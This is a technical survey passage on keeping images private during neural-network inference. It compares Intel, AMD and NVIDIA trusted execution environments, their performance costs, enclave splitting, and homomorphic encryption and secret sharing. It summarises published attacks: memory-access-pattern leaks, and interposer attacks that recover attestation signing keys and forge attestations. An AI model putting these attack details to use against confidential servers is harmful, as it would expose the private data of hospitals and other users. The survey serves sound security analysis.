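On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it manages. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the main TEEs for servers, prevent this. Each protects a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. The processor blocks attempts from outside the virtual machine to read its memory. It also encrypts data on the way to the memory chips with a temporary key specific to that virtual machine, and decrypts the data on the way back. Once the key is gone, any data left in the chips is unreadable.

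*Attestation* lets the user check that these protections are switched on. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A hospital could check the signature and the fingerprint before sending an X-ray. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. The hospital therefore has to trust Intel or AMD instead of the cloud provider.

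Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If an attested program writes every picture to an unencrypted log, the attestation will still be valid. A TEE also does not protect a program from others in the same virtual machine, so the malicious plug-in in Ibrahim and colleagues' scenario could still read leftover prompts if it ran alongside the model.

### What NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt

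A GPU can't do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted pixels. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an outside analysis of NVIDIA's H100, explains that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while it works. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, which began with the H100, therefore protect data with encryption outside the GPU and access control inside it.

The confidential virtual machine encrypts the image and puts it in a *bounce buffer*, a part of main memory that the rest of the machine can read. The GPU fetches the image, decrypts it and stores it in protected memory. Firewalls block the main processor and other devices from reading this memory. The encryption includes a number that changes with each message, so sending the same picture twice gives two unrelated ciphertexts (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

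The details differ between GPUs. The B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 below belong to the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's:

| Where the image is | H100 | B200 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's main memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | One GPU per virtual machine |
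| GPU's main memory | Access control only | Access control; no encryption documented | Encrypted |

The last row is the least certain. NVIDIA (2025) states in its August release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts data travelling to its external video memory, but does not say this about the other two. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100's memory is unprotected and that the B100, a close relative of the B200, added memory encryption. NVIDIA's documents confirm the new encryption between GPUs but do not confirm memory encryption, so I would assume that the B200's memory holds unencrypted pixels.

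The difference probably comes from where the memory chips are. The H100 and B200 have theirs in the same package as the processor, so there are no exposed wires to probe. The RTX PRO 6000 has separate memory chips on the circuit board. Gu and colleagues note that opening a package to reach the memory would be difficult and could easily destroy the chip. NVIDIA says its confidential mode is not meant to stop such "sophisticated physical attacks".

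A picture in an H100's memory is therefore safe from the operator's software only while the access controls work. The GPU also has to clear the picture from memory, which Nertney and Mandakolathur describe as a step before the virtual machine closes. Confidential mode also switches off the performance counters and the debugging port, and limits remote-management tools to basic information about the card's health. Confidential mode doesn't hide the GPU's power consumption from someone with a probe, because the GPU still computes on unencrypted pixels.

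Outsiders have few ways to check this because much of the system is closed. Gu's team had to infer how it works from patents, the open parts of NVIDIA's drivers and the messages passing between components.

### How much confidential mode slows inference

The GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed in confidential mode. The delays come from encrypting the data that enters and leaves the GPU and the instructions that start each piece of work. The published measurements are for language models, so they are only a rough guide for vision models.

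The lowest figures come from companies with an interest in the technology. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the B200 for the company Confidential.ai in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. NVIDIA published its own test of the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The H100 did worse in two other studies, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) and *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025).

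| Test | GPU | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | B200 | About 1–3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 | 11.5–20.2% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one GPU with unmodified software | B200 | 35–39% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, repeatedly loading different models | H100 | About 31–41% |

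(Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, which is the same as a loss of 31–41% with it.)

Software seems to matter at least as much as the chip. Asad and Grunseid found that starting each short GPU program took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with about 181 such programs per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. When they bundled all the programs into a single submission, confidential mode made the step only 4% longer.

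Based on these measurements, starting one GPU program for each of ResNet-50's 50 layers would add about 0.6 milliseconds to each run, and sending its 0.6-megabyte input through the encrypted link would take about 0.1 milliseconds. Together, these delays could be a large share of the time for a single picture on a fast GPU. Processing many pictures together would spread the delay for starting programs across all of them, and bundling would remove most of that delay.

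Vision services may also have to change their preprocessing. NVIDIA warns in its release notes that NPP, its library of fast image operations, might not work in confidential mode. A bug limited the number of videos that a Blackwell GPU could decode at once.

### Keeping only the revealing layers in an enclave

Before confidential GPUs existed, designers had to choose which parts of a network to protect. Intel's SGX, an older TEE, gave a program a small protected area called an *enclave*. On common Intel processors in 2018, all enclaves shared 128 megabytes of protected memory and code inside them couldn't use a GPU, so a large vision network would have run very slowly in one.

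*YerbaBuena* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which has the same lead author as the H100 analysis, proposed splitting the network. The team illustrated the privacy risk with a photograph of a Tesla's dashboard. Its map showed the car in a tunnel on the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland, and its speedometer read 53 miles per hour. When the team displayed the early layers' features as images, a person could still make out much of this information. Deeper features looked meaningless, but feature inversion might still work on them. Even the five most likely classes, including "limousine" and "cab", showed that the picture involved a vehicle.

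The design keeps the early layers and their weights in the enclave, runs the less sensitive layers on faster hardware outside it, and protects the class names at the end. Users encrypt their pictures so that only the enclave can read them. The system also has to stop the attacker from running pictures through the protected layers.

Features that leave the enclave are exposed just as they are in split inference, so it matters which layer they come from. At a shallow split, hiding the weights is not enough to protect the input images, as He and colleagues showed by training a substitute for the layers whose weights were hidden.

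The ban on outside queries matters even more because FIA-Flow needs only a few thousand known pictures and their features. The 2018 design therefore suits a hospital running a private model better than a service that accepts pictures from anyone. A confidential GPU avoids the problem by keeping the whole network inside the protected area.

### What memory accesses reveal about an encrypted image

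Encrypting memory hides its contents, but someone watching the machine may still see which locations a program uses and when. *Privado* (Grover, Tople et al., 2018) showed that these access patterns can be enough to identify an image's class.

The leak came from the step that sets negative features to zero, max(0, x). The software in the study checked each value and wrote a zero only if the value wasn't positive. Given the values 3, −1, 4 and −2, it would write to memory only for the second and fourth. The pattern of writes therefore shows which features are active, and pictures of the same kind of object tend to activate similar features.

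The attacker controls the operating system, which decides how much memory the enclave gets and can see when the enclave needs more. They first run their own labelled pictures through the model and record the memory patterns, then train a simple classifier to predict the class from those patterns. The classifier was right 97% of the time on handwritten digits and 71% of the time on CIFAR-10 pictures, nearly as accurate as the models under attack, which were right 99% and 79% of the time.

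This leak reveals an image's label but not the image itself. Grover and colleagues tested two small networks with ten classes each and did not try to reconstruct the images. In a medical model, however, the label may be the diagnosis, which is often the most sensitive information.

The fix is to make the program do the same thing for every value, for example by writing a result whether or not it has changed. Grover and colleagues automated this for Torch, a machine-learning library, and measured an average slowdown of 17.18% across 11 networks. They did not address leaks through running time. A separate program that decodes or crops the photographs would need the same change.

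Newer TEEs still have leaks of this general kind. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, an attack called TDXRay reconstructed language-model prompts from inside encrypted virtual machines. This is weak evidence about vision models because it is a brief mention on a personal site and doesn't concern images.

### Cheap hardware between the processor and its memory

In 2025, researchers demonstrated two attacks that let someone with physical access defeat the memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's server processors. Both used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

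Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that cost less than 50 euros. The interposer alters the signals to the memory so that a request for one location reaches another, which gives the attacker access to memory that should be off limits. According to KU Leuven, the attack worked on both companies' servers and left no trace, and data-centre maintenance staff, for example, could install the interposer. The attack also defeated the firmware fixes that followed the team's earlier BadRAM attack, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk about both attacks.

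*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that only observes memory traffic. The researchers built an interposer for DDR5, the newer type of server memory, for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of set-up. The attacker also needs to control the operating system, as a dishonest operator would.

The attack exploits a shortcut in the encryption. Intel's server processors turn a block of data m at address a into

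c = E_k(a, m),

where k is the secret key. Writing the same data to the same address always gives the same c, so an observer can recognise repeated values without knowing the key. NVIDIA's encrypted link avoids this by including a number that changes each time. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers also had stronger encryption, but they could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version protects up to a terabyte.

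Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel processor's signing key by watching for repeated values while the processor signed an attestation. With the key, they could produce valid attestations for software running without protection. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and they passed NVIDIA's checks this way while running a language-model application outside any TEE. On AMD's latest server processors, they extracted a signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine.

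Neither team is reported to have recovered an image. The interposer in TEE.fail could observe only one of the server's many memory channels, so reading a whole picture might be difficult. The forged attestation is the greater threat to private images. A hospital could carry out every recommended check, receive valid answers, and then send its X-rays to a machine whose operator can read them in full without model inversion.

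### The manufacturers' replies and the position in 2026

Intel (2025) said that such physical attacks remained out of scope after TEE.fail, and described Battering RAM as specific to an older generation of its server processors with DDR4 memory. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also called physical attacks out of scope and said it had no plans for a fix.

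NVIDIA's white paper, published two months before TEE.fail, lists protection against interposers on main memory as a goal of confidential mode. But that memory is attached to the Intel or AMD processor, and neither company promises to protect it against such an attack.

By 2026, Intel had indicated that a software update couldn't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some services now check a machine's location as well as its software, and accept only processors known to be in a secure data centre. This is sensible, but it means trusting the data centre's staff again, which a TEE was supposed to make unnecessary.

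NVIDIA has since extended encryption to every connection across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors in its Vera Rubin system, according to VentureBeat. The processors are NVIDIA's own, so the company no longer depends on Intel or AMD for them. Whether this stops an attack like TEE.fail depends on whether the memory encryption also produces different output each time it encrypts the same data.

For most people, a trusted execution environment (TEE) is a large improvement over an ordinary server, where a curious administrator or a compromised hypervisor can read memory without physical access to the machine. A TEE blocks both, but its protection is much weaker when the suspected attacker is the operator, who has unsupervised physical access to the server.

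### Computing without decrypting the image

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the user can read. In one well-known type, multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them, and raising a ciphertext to the power w multiplies the number inside by w. If E(x_i) is the encrypted value of pixel i and w_i is a filter's weight, the server can therefore calculate

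Π_i E(x_i)^{w_i} = E(Σ_i w_i x_i).

The right-hand side is the encrypted output of the filter, and the server never has access to the unencrypted pixels. Other types of encryption also let the server multiply two encrypted numbers. Setting negative numbers to zero is harder because it isn't a sum or a product, so designers often replace that step with an approximation.

*Secret sharing* instead divides the image among several servers. Suppose their arithmetic wraps around to 0 after 255. A pixel of 200 can then be split into the shares 77, 190 and 189, which add up to 456, or 200 after wrapping around. The first two shares are random, and the third is chosen to make the total correct. Each of three servers receives two of the shares, which reveal nothing about the pixel without the third.

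The servers can also multiply a hidden pixel x by a hidden weight w. Writing each as the sum of its shares gives nine products:

xw = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)(w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

The server with shares 1 and 2 can calculate x₁w₁, x₁w₂ and x₂w₁, and the other two can cover the remaining six in the same way. The three subtotals add up to xw. (In practice, the servers also add random numbers that cancel out, so that the subtotals give nothing away.)

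The servers have to exchange messages each time they set negative features to zero, because whether a number is negative depends on all of its shares. A vision network does this for hundreds of thousands of features per layer, so fast connections between the servers are important. Privacy also depends on the servers not colluding, since any two of the three hold all the shares. The arrangement therefore offers little protection if one company runs all three.

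*CryptGPU* (2021) measured the cost of secret sharing with the work running on GPUs:

| Network | One image at a time | Per image, in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.91 seconds | 0.017 seconds |
| VGG-16 | 2.14 seconds | 0.18 seconds |

It could also run ResNet-152, one of the deepest networks in common use, on ImageNet pictures. A second or two may be acceptable to a patient waiting for one result. But ordinary inference on a GPU was about 1,000 times faster, so a service with millions of users would need far more hardware. These results are five years old, and newer GPUs and methods have probably improved on them. Even a tenfold improvement would leave the system about 100 times slower than ordinary inference, while a well-configured TEE is only a few percent slower.

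### Why the decrypted scores can still leak

Encrypting the computation does not limit what the output reveals. Secret sharing and homomorphic encryption aim to ensure that nobody learns more than the output and what can be inferred from it. Yang and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker may be able to roughly reconstruct the image from a full list of confidence scores.

The risk arises when the scores go to someone who doesn't have the picture but can query the model, such as an insurer that receives a clinic's results. A TEE has the same limitation because it has to release an answer to be useful. Grover and colleagues explicitly excluded model inversion from the attacks Privado protects against.

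Encryption may make some attacks harder to notice. A service can count and limit a customer's encrypted queries, but it can't look at the pictures to see whether the customer is searching for a face from the training data.

The servers could find the winning label while everything is still encrypted and decrypt only that label. With 1,000 classes, this takes 999 comparisons between hidden scores. Comparisons are the slow part of these methods, but a single early layer already needs hundreds of thousands of them, so 999 more add little. The larger drawback is losing the other scores, as with any label-only answer.
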